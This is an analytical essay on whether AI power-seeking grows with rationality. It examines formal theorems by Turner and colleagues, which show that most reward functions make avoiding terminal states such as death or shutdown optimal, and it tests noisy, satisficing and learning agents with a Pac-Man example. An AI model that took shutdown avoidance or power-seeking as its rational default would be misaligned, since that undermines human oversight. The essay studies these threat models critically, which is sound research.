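# Does power-seeking rise with rationality? What the formal results show for perfect, noisy and limited agents

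## How the theorems count goals, and what it means for an agent to be more rational

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to want many of the same means. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to collect stamps both do better if they keep existing, hold resources and know more about the world. Philosophers and computer scientists who worry about artificial intelligence are particularly interested in power as one of these means. They reason that if power helps with nearly every goal, then nearly every capable agent will seek it, including machines whose goals nobody chose carefully.

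Power-seeking theorems are attempts to formalize this idea. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. It assumed agents that always take the best available course of action for their goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to agents that choose noisily, settle for good enough, or even pick the worst option.

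Suppose an agent with an unknown goal is somewhat more likely than not to seek power. Does making the agent more rational gradually raise that likelihood until power-seeking is almost certain?

Some writers think power-seeking does rise with rationality. According to Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, convergence "becomes truer" as agents get better at achieving their goals, just as two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks because both engines have the same goal, while the open question is about agents with different goals. Turner and Tadepalli also expect more powerful training methods to produce stronger tendencies. The entry *instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong makes the more guarded claim that, at most, the vast majority of goals would imply a convergent strategy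 by default. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants for argument's sake that an AI's desires are drawn at random, but still asks whether any version of the thesis is both true and strong enough to make catastrophe the default.

Whether power-seeking rises with rationality matters because power can be useful to agents without their taking it at any cost. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will probably pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. If more rational agents sought power more strongly, that might take an argument part of the way from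 the first two claims to the third.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, grades tendencies by strength. He imagines an agent with a randomly generated goal choosing between two options, one of which ranks higher (in power, say). The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked option as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. All of Tarsney's agents maximize perfectly, so his scale doesn't show whether rationality makes a tendency stronger.

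### The three-outcome example

Turner and Tadepalli explain their results with a simple scene from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man stands at a junction. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. These are the only three possible outcomes. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the cherry and the apple.

Here, an agent is anything that chooses among courses of action, and a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it might face. Each policy leads to an outcome lottery, a probability distribution over the final outcomes. For example, "go left" leads to death with probability 1, while "go right, then flip a coin" leads to the cherry or the apple, each with probability ½. In this example, the agent can also bring about any of the three outcomes for certain.

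A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The agent values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. For an agent that values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, going left is worth 10 and the coin flip is worth 2.5.

An agent can value death at 10 because the theorems cover every goal it could have, including wanting to die. These values are unrelated to the game's own score.

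Going right counts as power-seeking in this setting because a living Pac-Man can still reach more than one outcome. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many goals. The definition includes nothing about other people or control over them. As Thorstad notes, an agent could seek power in this sense to be in the best position to benefit humanity or save the whales.

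A permutation reassigns the same numbers, here 10, 5 and 0, among the outcomes. There are six possible assignments, including the original one.

| Utility function | Death (A) | Cherry (B) | Apple (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

These six make up an orbit, the set of all versions of a utility function that permutation can produce. Every row has the same orbit, so you can start from any of them. Three different numbers give an orbit of six members, and ten give 3,628,800. Orbits are smaller when numbers repeat. Utilities of 10, 0 and 0 would give only three versions, one for each place the 10 could go.

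The theorems count goals within orbits because the probability of each goal would depend on what one believed beforehand. Turner and colleagues point out that if you are sure the agent cares only about a state that lies to the left, going left is optimal with probability 1, and no theorem about "most goals" changes that. The theorems instead count the shuffled versions of a goal, whichever goal you start with.

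### What "most" means

The theorems need a precise way to say that most members of an orbit favour B. Write p(B | u) for the probability that an agent with utility function u ends up in B, and p(A | u) for the probability that it ends up in A. Turner and Tadepalli write that B beats A "for most" members, with strength n, when every utility function u satisfies this inequality:

(number of u′ in the orbit of u with p(B | u′) > p(A | u′)) ≥ n × (number of u′ in the orbit of u with p(B | u′) < p(A | u′))

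At least n times as many members of the orbit favour B over A as favour A over B. Here n is at least 1, and the earlier paper on optimal agents used only n = 1. Turner and colleagues compare this count to a vote in which each member casts one ballot. With n = 1, the larger set, B, must get at least as many votes as A. With n = 2, it must get at least twice as many.

Members for which the two probabilities are equal count for neither side, so the relation can hold even when most of the orbit does not strictly favour B. Suppose two of the six utility functions favour B, one favours A and three are tied. The relation holds with n = 2, although only a third of the orbit strictly favours B. If all six were tied, the relation would hold for any n, since zero is at least n times zero. Strength n guarantees that at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favours B, which is two thirds for n = 2, only when there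 are no ties.

The relation also depends only on the sign of the difference. A utility function for which the agent survives with probability 0.51 counts once for B, and so does one for which it survives with probability 1. The count leaves out the size of the difference, which is what someone would want to know if they were worried that a slight tendency will become a certainty.

### Three measures of a tendency

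For this reason one number won't do, and the cases that follow use three.

Orbit share is the fraction of goals in the orbit for which the agent is strictly more likely to end in B than in A. It takes the theorems' count of goals that favor B and divides it by the total number in the orbit, including those for which A and B are equally likely.

The average probability is the sum of p(B | u) over the whole orbit divided by the number of members, so it depends on how strongly each member favors or disfavors B.

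Decisiveness is how close the probability of a choice comes to 0 or 1 under a single goal. In the Pac-Man example, it can be measured as the larger of p(A | u) and p(B | u). It doesn't depend on which option the agent favors, so an agent that is certain to die is as decisive as one that is certain to live.

Two invented agents show how much these can differ. Agent X survives with probability 5/6 under each of the six utility functions. Agent Y is certain to survive under five of them and certain to die under the sixth.

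| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit share | 100% | 83% |
| Average probability | 83% | 83% |
| Decisiveness (every goal) | 83% | 100% |

X is more inclined to seek power than Y by orbit share, but the two are equal by average probability. Y is more decisive, though for one of its six goals that means walking straight into the ghost. If X turned into Y, its tendency to seek power would weaken by the first measure and stay the same by the second, while the agent would become much more predictable. The claim that "power-seeking rises with rationality" is therefore not definite until someone specifies which measure is supposed to rise.

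Average probability is the closest of the three to a forecast, but only if agents' actual goals follow what Tarsney calls a symmetric distribution, in which every assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as each of its permutations. Each member of an orbit then deserves equal weight, and the average over the orbit is the chance that an agent drawn from it ends in B. Tarsney adopts symmetry to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, not to describe how agents are built.

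Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that their voting picture gives every member of the orbit the same weight, and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. Thorstad goes much further, arguing that an agent acts on the values it has, so the values it would have had under some reshuffling tell us little about what it will do. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values puts robbery on top, so crime ranks highest in half the orbit. Adding blackmail and murder, with values of their own, expands the orbit to 24 members, and some crime ranks highest in 18 of them. Thorstad's chance of committing a crime does not rise from a half to three quarters when these options are added.

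The objection seems right as a warning against reading orbit share or average probability as the odds that a particular machine will seek power, especially if its makers worked to give it decent goals. It matters less for the question about rationality. One can still take a fixed orbit, change how well the agent pursues each goal in it, and see whether either measure rises, although the answer might differ if the goals were weighted unequally. The objection doesn't apply to decisiveness, because decisiveness doesn't average over goals.

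### What "more rational" can mean

The phrase "more rational" is just as ambiguous. The literature on these theorems contains at least five ways for an agent to be more rational, with different effects, though people talk as if there were only one.

One dial controls noise in the choice among final outcomes. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(u/T), the exponential of the outcome's utility u divided by a number T called the temperature. When T is very large the utilities hardly matter and the agent chooses almost at random. As T shrinks towards zero, the best outcome takes nearly all of the probability. More rational means colder. (There is also territory below randomness: Turner and Tadepalli define an agent that always chooses the outcome with the lowest utility.)

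An agent can also search harder. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, it draws k outcome lotteries at random from those available and takes the best one it drew. When k = 1, the choice is random, but when k is in the hundreds, a Pac-Man with three outcomes to sample will almost always choose the best one.

An agent can also become more rational by raising its standard for an acceptable outcome. A satisficer sets a threshold and chooses at random among the options that meet it. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, a threshold of 0 allows all three outcomes, a threshold of 3 allows two, and a threshold of 7 allows only the best. A threshold of 11 is too high, because no outcome meets it and the agent has nothing to choose from. A quantilizer is similar, but it ranks the options and draws from a top fraction of them, so a smaller fraction makes the agent stricter.

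At the lowest level of rationality, the temperature version, the search version and the satisficer all become the same agent, which picks a final outcome blindly and then always reaches it. This is an odd sort of irrationality, because most agents we would call incompetent make mistakes along the way.

Rationality can instead be measured by how often an agent errs at each step. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning the steering wheel at random is not the same as driving to a randomly chosen destination. A Pac-Man who picks an outcome at random is equally likely to end at the ghost, the cherry or the apple, but if he presses buttons at random, his chance of reaching a fruit depends on how many correct moves it takes to get there. For the Pac-Man who presses the wrong buttons, becoming more rational means making fewer errors. At his least rational, he controls neither where he wants to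 go nor whether he gets there.

The last way an agent can become more rational is by learning better. So far the agent has known from the start what outcomes exist and how to reach them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to find out through trial, error and reward. If it never finds the apple during training, it can't learn to prefer it, however many points the apple is worth. A better learning algorithm explores more, so the agent can pursue more outcomes, as well as pursue them more reliably. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable when permuting its goal can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one, and they argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable because they explore more capably. They expect stronger training to bring stronger power-seeking tendencies, but that is a claim about learning. It doesn't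 follow that lowering the temperature of an agent that already knows every outcome would have the same effect.

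## The perfectly rational agent

A perfectly rational agent has no noise in its choices, makes no mistakes in carrying them out and has nothing left to learn, so it takes the best course of action open to it. Turner and colleagues proved their 2021 theorems about this agent. If power-seeking approaches certainty as agents become more rational, it should be certain in a perfectly rational agent.

### States, visits and POWER

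The theorems are about an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decision-making. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and serves as the utility function. The agent multiplies any reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, while one with γ near 0 cares almost entirely about immediate reward.

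A policy's visit distribution records how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state if it follows that policy. The entry for a state x is:

f(x) = sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × (probability that the agent is in x at step t)

The value of a policy is the sum of each entry in its visit distribution multiplied by that state's reward. The perfectly rational agent picks the policy with the highest value. A living Pac-Man has more options than a dead one in the precise sense that many visit distributions are available to him. A dead Pac-Man has only one, since he spends all his remaining time on the "game over" screen.

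As γ approaches 1, only an agent's long-run average reward matters, so the states it passes through on the way stop counting. In the three-outcome example, which belongs to this setting, Pac-Man's average reward depends on where he ends up for good, not on the corridor that takes him there.

Turner and colleagues write their measure of power in capitals to mark it as a technical term:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

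V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over all future steps into a weighted average per step, which stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A patient Pac-Man's POWER in a state is the best utility he can reach from it, averaged over the six utility functions. Once dead, he gets whatever death is worth, which averages 5. Once he has turned right, he gets the better of the two fruits, which is worth 10 under four of the functions and 5 under the other two, for an average of about 8.3. At the junction, all three outcomes are still open, so his POWER is 10. Turning either way therefore reduces his POWER, but turning right reduces it less. Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative in this way. One action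 seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much of it.

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it, because the formula averages over many goals and gives no special weight to the agent's own. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. Every long-run outcome worth having after the second action is also available after the first, but for most goals the first action is a detour. Large gains for a few goals can raise POWER, because it depends on the mean value of the best policy, but the probability that an action is optimal depends only on the share of goals for which it is best.

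### Fitting one set of options inside another

To show that most goals favour one action over another, Turner and colleagues compare the sets of options that the two actions leave open. Set B contains a copy of set A if you can turn every visit distribution in A into one in B by swapping some states in pairs and leaving the rest alone. In the Pac-Man example, swapping death with the cherry turns "dead forever" into "cherry forever", so B contains a copy of A.

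One result holds for every discount rate. Suppose the visit distributions available after going right contain a copy of those available after going left, and the agent has no other way to reach the states on either side. Then going right is optimal for most reward functions, in the voting sense with n = 1, and for most of them it is also POWER-seeking. The condition is hard to meet because the copy has to match the timing of every visit.

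Another result, for agents that maximize average reward, does not depend on timing. It requires only that the long-run patterns match, however the agent reaches them. It implies that such agents tend not to settle permanently in any particular state when others are available. For most reward functions, a robot may still cross the middle of a room, but it won't stay there forever. Death in Pac-Man and shutdown in many models of an artificial agent are states with no exit. An agent that enters one stays there, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid them.

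The proof is a counting argument, and the six utility functions are enough to illustrate it. Each is written as a triple (death, cherry, apple) giving the utility of each outcome. Death has the highest utility in two of the six.

- From (10, 5, 0), swapping death with the cherry gives (5, 10, 0), and swapping death with the apple gives (0, 5, 10).
- From (10, 0, 5), the same two swaps give (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10).

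The two swaps turn each goal that favours death into two goals that favour survival. The resulting goals are all different. One swap always puts the cherry on top and the other always puts the apple on top, and because repeating a swap restores the original goal, the same swap can't turn two different goals into one. So at least twice as many goals favour survival as favour death. In this orbit, four favour survival and two favour death. Any three different utilities would give the same count, however small the differences between them.

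### From "most" to a number

The 2021 theorems cover only n = 1, even where several different swaps would work. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million such swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and Turner and Tadepalli answered yes.

In their version, B contains n copies of A if there are n swaps, each of which carries A to its own place inside B without disturbing the other copies. Let a be the number of goals in an orbit that strictly favour A, b the number that strictly favour B, and t the number of ties. Each goal counted in a yields n different goals counted in b, so b is at least n × a. The share of the orbit that favours B at least weakly is then:

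(b + t)/(a + b + t) ≥ b/(a + b) ≥ n/(n + 1)

(If every goal is a tie, the share is simply 1.)

The word "weakly" covers ties, which arise when outcomes have equal utility. With utilities of 10, 10 and 0, all three members of the orbit favour survival at least weakly, but in two of them death ties with a fruit for first place.

| Copies of A in B (n) | Pac-Man example | Share of the orbit guaranteed to favour B at least weakly | Largest share that can strictly favour A |
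|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fruit | 1/2 (50%) | 50% |
| 2 | Cherry and apple | 2/3 (66.7%) | 33.3% |
| 3 | Three fruits | 3/4 (75%) | 25% |
| 1,000 | A thousand fruits | 1,000/1,001 (99.9%) | 0.1% |

Turner and Tadepalli apply the bound to a small environment that Turner and colleagues had used as their running example. The agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is a dead end. Each of the other three counts as a copy of the dead end, so avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit. The older theorem guaranteed only half. The full game of Pac-Man has thousands of states where the agent could settle, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal there.

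The number of copies, n, depends on the ratio between the sizes of the two sets of options. If dying offered two outcomes and living offered four, n would still be 2. The bound can be lower than the true fraction because it counts only whole copies. With two outcomes on the left and three on the right, only one copy fits, so the theorem guarantees that the right-hand side has the best outcome in at least half of the orbit. If all five utilities differ, each outcome has the highest utility equally often, so the best outcome is on the right in three fifths of the orbit. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a fractional version of their theorem that would recover the three fifths in general, but did not prove it.

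Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, turns the guaranteed share of an orbit into a probability. If the utilities of the outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and the copies are distinct in the way just described, then B is at least as good as A with probability n/(n + 1) or more. Drawing utilities this way is one case of the symmetric ignorance about goals that Tarsney assumes.

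The guarantee also covers one comparison at a time, and the goals that don't favour keeping options open could differ from one fork to the next. Turner conjectures a bound for many comparisons at once, which amounts to adding up the exceptions. With two forks and n = 2 at each, up to a third of the goals could be exceptions at the first fork and another third at the second, so only a third are guaranteed to favour keeping options open at both. With ten forks and n = 1,000 at each, about 99% are still guaranteed to do so at every fork.

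### What optimization can and cannot add

A perfectly rational Pac-Man survives under four of his six possible goals, so his orbit share is two thirds. His average probability of survival is also two thirds, because without ties his probability of survival under each goal is either 0 or 1. His decisiveness is 100%, so the only uncertainty is about which goal he has.

A perfect agent in this environment survives under two thirds of its possible goals, and improving it cannot raise that share. It already makes no mistakes, and better search would find the same best outcome. The tendency to seek power therefore does not approach certainty here as agents approach perfection. Raising the share would require changing the agent's options or the range of goals it might have.

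An equally rational Pac-Man in a maze with a thousand fruits survives under at least 99.9% of each orbit. The two Pac-Men are equally good at getting what they want, so the difference between them comes from the number of fruits. Nearly all perfectly rational agents may well avoid death in a rich environment, though Thorstad's objection to counting permutations applies to 99.9% as much as to two thirds.

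Under the conditions of the theorems, perfect optimization combined with many options makes power-seeking optimal for almost every permuted goal. This is often confused with the claim that optimization itself explains why the proportion of goals is so high, which doesn't follow. With only one fruit, survival and death are each optimal for one goal, even for a perfect optimizer.

### Goals that depend on features

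The counts so far assume that a goal can assign a separate reward to every outcome. In practice, people usually reward an artificial agent for features of the outcome, such as points scored or items collected, so two outcomes with the same features receive the same reward. The relevant orbit then comes from shuffling the weights on those features, and the number of copies can rise or fall.

In a small grid, an agent can settle in one of two squares on the left or one of three on the right. If each square can have its own reward, only one whole copy of the left fits inside the right, and the theorem guarantees that going right is optimal for at least half of each orbit. Now the grid and the agent's skill stay the same, but the reward depends only on the shape drawn on a square. The left has a triangle, and the right has a circle and a star. There are two ways to swap the triangle for a shape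 on the right, so n rises from 1 to 2 and the guaranteed share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

A coarser description can weaken the tendency instead. If Pac-Man's reward depends only on whether he gets a fruit, there are two features, "dead" and "fruit". Swapping their weights turns a goal that favours one into a goal that favours the other, so the orbit splits evenly between them. This would hold even with a thousand fruits, because they all count as the same feature.

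Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. Their agent is a perfect maximizer that cares only about what is on the screen at step 1,000. If every possible screen can have its own reward, the screens that require leaving the first room vastly outnumber the rest, so n is very large and nearly every permuted goal favours leaving. Suppose instead that the reward is a weighted count of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player is carrying. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. Leaving therefore offers three copies of the outcomes available by staying, and the guarantee drops to three quarters.

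Features can also remove the guarantee altogether. Turner proves that a symmetry between outcomes carries over to features if swapping two outcomes has the same effect on their features as swapping the features themselves. Suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of its two map coordinates, and going left takes it to (−1, −1) while going right takes it to (1, 1). The agent goes right if the weights are 2 and 3, and left if they are −2 and −3. Exchanging the two weights changes neither choice, so every member of the first orbit goes right and every member of the second goes left, and no tendency toward either direction holds across orbits.

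This makes n hard to determine from the environment alone. An environment may contain a trillion distinguishable futures, but a goal expressed in four features distinguishes far fewer of them. Anyone who argues that power-seeking is nearly universal because there are so many possible futures needs to explain why the agent's possible goals would distinguish between those futures, and why shuffling those goals produces others that the agent might plausibly have.

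### Symmetry, patience and knowledge

The proof requires the copies to be exact. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in an environment can prevent an exact match between two sets of options, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work. The tendency may still exist without an exact match, since the agent may still have far more to gain on one side, but this proof doesn't establish it.

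Discounting matters because a perfectly rational agent can be impatient. Suppose the ghost reaches Pac-Man on his first step to the left, while either fruit lies five steps to the right along a corridor worth nothing. With death worth 5 and the better fruit worth 10, a Pac-Man with γ = 0.9 values death at 45 and the fruit at about 59, so he goes right. At γ = 0.8 the values are 20 and about 16.4, so he goes left. Four of the six assignments now favour death, although he is still choosing perfectly. This is an illustration and not a counterexample to the theorem, because the full orbit would also shuffle the rewards of the corridor squares. Turner and colleagues proved their widely applicable result only for average reward, where delay doesn't matter. Turner later extended it to discount rates sufficiently close to 1 for almost all orbits. The exceptions are orbits in which outcomes tie on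 average reward, so the rewards collected along the way decide between them. One example is the orbit of a goal that rewards only one state.

The theorems also assume that the agent can see the state it is in and knows where every action leads. Without that knowledge, a different choice can count as power-seeking. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent at a fork with an astronomical number of available actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one outcome, a second action leads to another, and all the rest lead to a third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find both outcomes on the left but only one on the right. Its best policies then achieve more across a range of goals if it goes left, so left is the power-seeking choice under a version of POWER that Turner and colleagues adapt to limited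 agents. An agent that knows every action would seek power by going right, where it can reach three outcomes instead of two.

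## The Boltzmann-rational agent that chooses among final outcomes

A perfectly rational Pac-Man survives under four of his six possible goals. Suppose he still knows all three outcomes and reaches whichever one he picks, but sometimes picks an outcome he values less. Although his goal now has less influence over what he does, his average probability of survival across the six goals stays at exactly two thirds however noisy his choices become, and the share of goals under which he is more likely to live than die goes up.

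### Choosing with a temperature

Turner and Tadepalli define this agent over a finite menu C of outcome lotteries. For any set X of options on the menu, and any temperature T above zero, the probability that the agent picks something in X is:

Boltzmann_T(X | C, u) = (sum over x in X of e^(u(x)/T)) ÷ (sum over c in C of e^(u(c)/T))

Here u(x) is the expected utility of option x. (A later line in the same appendix multiplies by T where it should divide, which would make the hottest agents the most rational. The definition has it the right way round.)

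Pac-Man can choose any of three outcomes with certainty: death, the cherry or the apple. At T = 1, an outcome worth 10 gets a weight of e^10, or about 22,026. An outcome worth 5 gets about 148, and an outcome worth 0 gets 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities that Turner and Tadepalli report for this example.

| Value of death | Utility functions | Probability of survival | Probability of death |
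|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 2 | .007 | .993 |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | .993 | .007 |
| 0 | 4 and 6 | 1 (rounded) | .000 |

This Pac-Man behaves almost like a perfect one, going against his goal less than once in a hundred games. T = 1 is a low temperature here only because the utilities are 5 apart. If they were 0.05 apart, he would choose almost at random. Multiplying every utility and the temperature by the same positive number doesn't change his choice probabilities, so a temperature means little without the scale of the utilities.

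Why this formula and not some other way of being unreliable? One answer comes from Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Their agent starts with a prior policy, which is how it would choose if it did no planning at all, and planning moves it away from that policy at a cost. It ends up with the choice probabilities that maximize

expected utility − T × (divergence of the choice from the prior policy)

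where the divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. T is then the price of planning. If planning is cheap the agent finds the best outcome, and if it is very expensive the agent falls back on its prior. Ortega and Lee don't suppose that the agent weighs this cost itself. It tries to get the best outcome, runs out of resources, and looks to an outside observer as if it had been making the trade all along. When the prior gives every option the same probability, the result is exactly Turner and Tadepalli's formula.

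### The same guarantee at every temperature

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the guarantee for perfect agents still holds when choices are noisy, provided the swaps that carry A into B also map the whole menu C onto itself. Under that condition, their Proposition A.11 gives the same n for perfect maximizers, Boltzmann-rational agents at any temperature, agents that always pick the worst option, agents that sample k options and take the best, satisficers, and quantilizers. Pac-Man, for example, has n = 2 whether he is nearly perfect or nearly random.

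Their Theorem A.13 explains why so many different agents share one result. It applies to any rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options and the number of options. Under such a rule, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry also swaps their probabilities, because the options' labels have no effect.

The counting argument for a perfect Pac-Man therefore still works, with "gets more than half of the probability" in place of "has the highest utility". If death gets more than half under some goal, swapping its utility with either fruit's gives that fruit more than half. Both fruits can't have more than half at once, so the two swaps lead to different goals, and each goal that favours death again comes with two of its own that favour survival. (For larger sets the proof also uses the fact that adding options to a set never makes the agent less likely to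 end up in it.)

This argument also works for a Pac-Man who always picks his second-favourite outcome, because it doesn't assume that he prefers higher utilities to lower ones. He dies only when death is worth 5, which happens under two of the six goals, and survives under the other four. The theorem doesn't cover a Pac-Man who always turns left whatever he wants, because his rule depends on a label and reshuffling his utilities doesn't change his choice.

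Theorem A.13 partly addresses a worry that Thorstad raises and then sets aside. He notes that arguments from "power would help" to "agents will pursue power" often assume that artificial agents optimize goals in something like the sense of maximizing expected utility, and that this may not be obvious. The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximize expected utility, but it still assumes that expected utilities determine how the agent chooses, which is a strong assumption about a machine that may act from habit.

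But the breadth of the theorem also makes it weaker evidence about motives. An agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the theorem, though Turner and Tadepalli call it retargetable only "trivially". This agent survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. A maximizer, a minimizer and a random chooser all satisfy the same inequality, so satisfying it doesn't show how strongly an agent pursues its goal.

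### Why the average never moves

The theorem gives a minimum for the number of goals that favour survival. It doesn't give the average probability of survival, but we can calculate that exactly by again using the fact that the outcomes' labels don't matter.

Take any label-blind rule that always picks one of the three outcomes. Call the probability that it picks the outcome worth 10 p₁₀, and define p₅ and p₀ in the same way. These three numbers are the same under all six goals, because reshuffling the utilities changes which outcome is worth 10 but not how likely the agent is to pick it. They add up to 1. Death is worth 10 under two goals, 5 under two and 0 under two, so the average probability of death is:

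(2p₁₀ + 2p₅ + 2p₀) ÷ 6 = 2 ÷ 6 = 1/3

The average probability of survival is therefore 2/3 for any values of p₁₀, p₅ and p₀, including those at T = 1 (about .993, .007 and .00005) and at infinite temperature (1/3 each).

The same argument applies to any number of outcomes. If the agent's only options are d outcomes, each of which it can bring about for certain, then each outcome has an average probability of 1/d over the orbit. A set B of b outcomes has an average probability of b/d. With a thousand fruits and one ghost, the average probability of survival is 1,000/1,001, whether the agent is perfect or chooses at random. The result also holds when some outcomes have equal utility, because each member of the orbit then arises from the same number of permutations.

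The condition on the menu matters. Suppose Pac-Man has a fourth option, which is to go right and flip a coin between the cherry and the apple. A perfect Pac-Man never chooses it, because the better fruit is always worth more than the coin flip, so he still survives under four of the six goals. A Pac-Man who picks at random from the four options survives three times in four, so with this menu noise raises the average probability of survival from 67% to 75%.

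Rationality can also raise power-seeking on average. Suppose the left offers two different ghosts, which count as two different deaths, and a coin flip between them, while the right offers three fruits. The best of the five outcomes is a fruit in three fifths of the orbit, so perfect agents survive 60% of the time on average. A random agent survives 50% of the time, because three of its six options lead to death. The difference arises because noisy agents sometimes choose mixtures that no perfect agent would strictly prefer, and the only mixture here is on the left.

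Neither menu meets the conditions of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. In the first, swapping death and the cherry turns the coin flip between fruits into a gamble between death and the apple, which isn't on the menu. In the second, the left-hand side has a coin flip and the right-hand side doesn't, so the right doesn't contain a copy of the left. When every option is a certain outcome, neither problem arises and the average is fixed.

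### Why the orbit share rises with noise

The orbit share behaves differently, because it counts a goal in full as soon as survival is the slightest bit likelier than death.

Under the four goals that put a fruit on top, Pac-Man is likelier to live at every temperature. Only the two goals that put death on top can change sides. Under those, he is likelier to die as long as death has more weight than both fruits together:

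e^(10/T) > e^(5/T) + 1

Let x = e^(5/T). The two sides are equal when x² = x + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618. This gives T = 5/ln(1.618), or about 10.4. Four of the six goals favour survival at every temperature. The other two are tied at this temperature and favour survival only above it.

Even at a very high temperature, a Pac-Man who values death most picks death more often than he picks either fruit, but the two fruits together are more likely than death. The table shows how his choices change as he goes from choosing perfectly to choosing at random. The last column gives decisiveness, the larger of the two probabilities, averaged over the six goals.

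| Temperature | Survival if death is worth 10 | Survival if death is worth 5 | Survival if death is worth 0 | Orbit share | Average probability | Average decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4/6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 4/6 | 66.7% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 33.5% | 75.5% | 91.0% | 4/6 | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 69.3% | 81.4% | 4/6 | 66.7% | 67.1% |
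| 20 | 58.1% | 67.4% | 74.6% | 6/6 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Infinite | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 6/6 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

So if "power-seeking" means the orbit share, making this agent more rational reduces it. As Pac-Man's temperature falls from T = 20 to T = 1, the share of goals under which he favours survival drops from all of them to two thirds. The guarantee of n = 2 holds throughout, but it is a minimum that only the colder agents match exactly.

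The temperature above which every goal in the orbit favours survival depends on the goal's utilities. If they are 10, 9.9 and 0, that temperature is about 2.9, because death and the better fruit are nearly tied when death has the highest utility. If they are 10, 0 and 0, it is about 14.4. Having more fruits lowers it. With one ghost, a thousand fruits, and a goal that gives one outcome 10 and all the others 0, only one version of the goal in 1,001 ranks death highest, and even that one favours survival once T passes 10/ln(1,000), or about 1.4.

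The orbit share goes up because a goal that used to favour death strongly now favours it weakly, so the greater number of other outcomes outweighs it. It would be odd to describe this as an agent that wants power more as it gets more confused. A reader who commented on Turner and Tadepalli's forum post about the paper found that this way of counting can also produce a cycle. With three outcomes and three goals, each outcome can have probability 1/6 under one goal, 1/3 under another and 1/2 under the remaining one. If these probabilities are arranged in rotation, the first outcome is more likely than the second under two of the three goals, the second is more likely than the third under two, and the third is more likely than the first under two. Elections can produce the same kind of cycle when each voter ranks three candidates.

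The commenter suggested adding up the probabilities over the orbit instead of counting winners. By that method the three outcomes in the circle are equal, as they should be. For Pac-Man, the totals over all six goals are 4 for survival and 2 for death at every temperature, which is equivalent to the two-thirds average. This seems the better measure of how often agents will end up with power, and by this measure rationality makes no difference in this example.

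Noise lowers Pac-Man's average decisiveness from 100% to 66.7% as the temperature rises to 10.4, but no further. Above that temperature, he is more likely to survive than to die under every goal, so the larger of those two probabilities is always that of survival, which averages two thirds. Under a goal that ranks death highest, his decisiveness rises from 50% at the temperature where survival and death are equally likely to 66.7% at infinite temperature. The probability of the single most likely outcome keeps falling as the temperature rises, from 100% to one in three.

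### Searching harder instead of choosing more coldly

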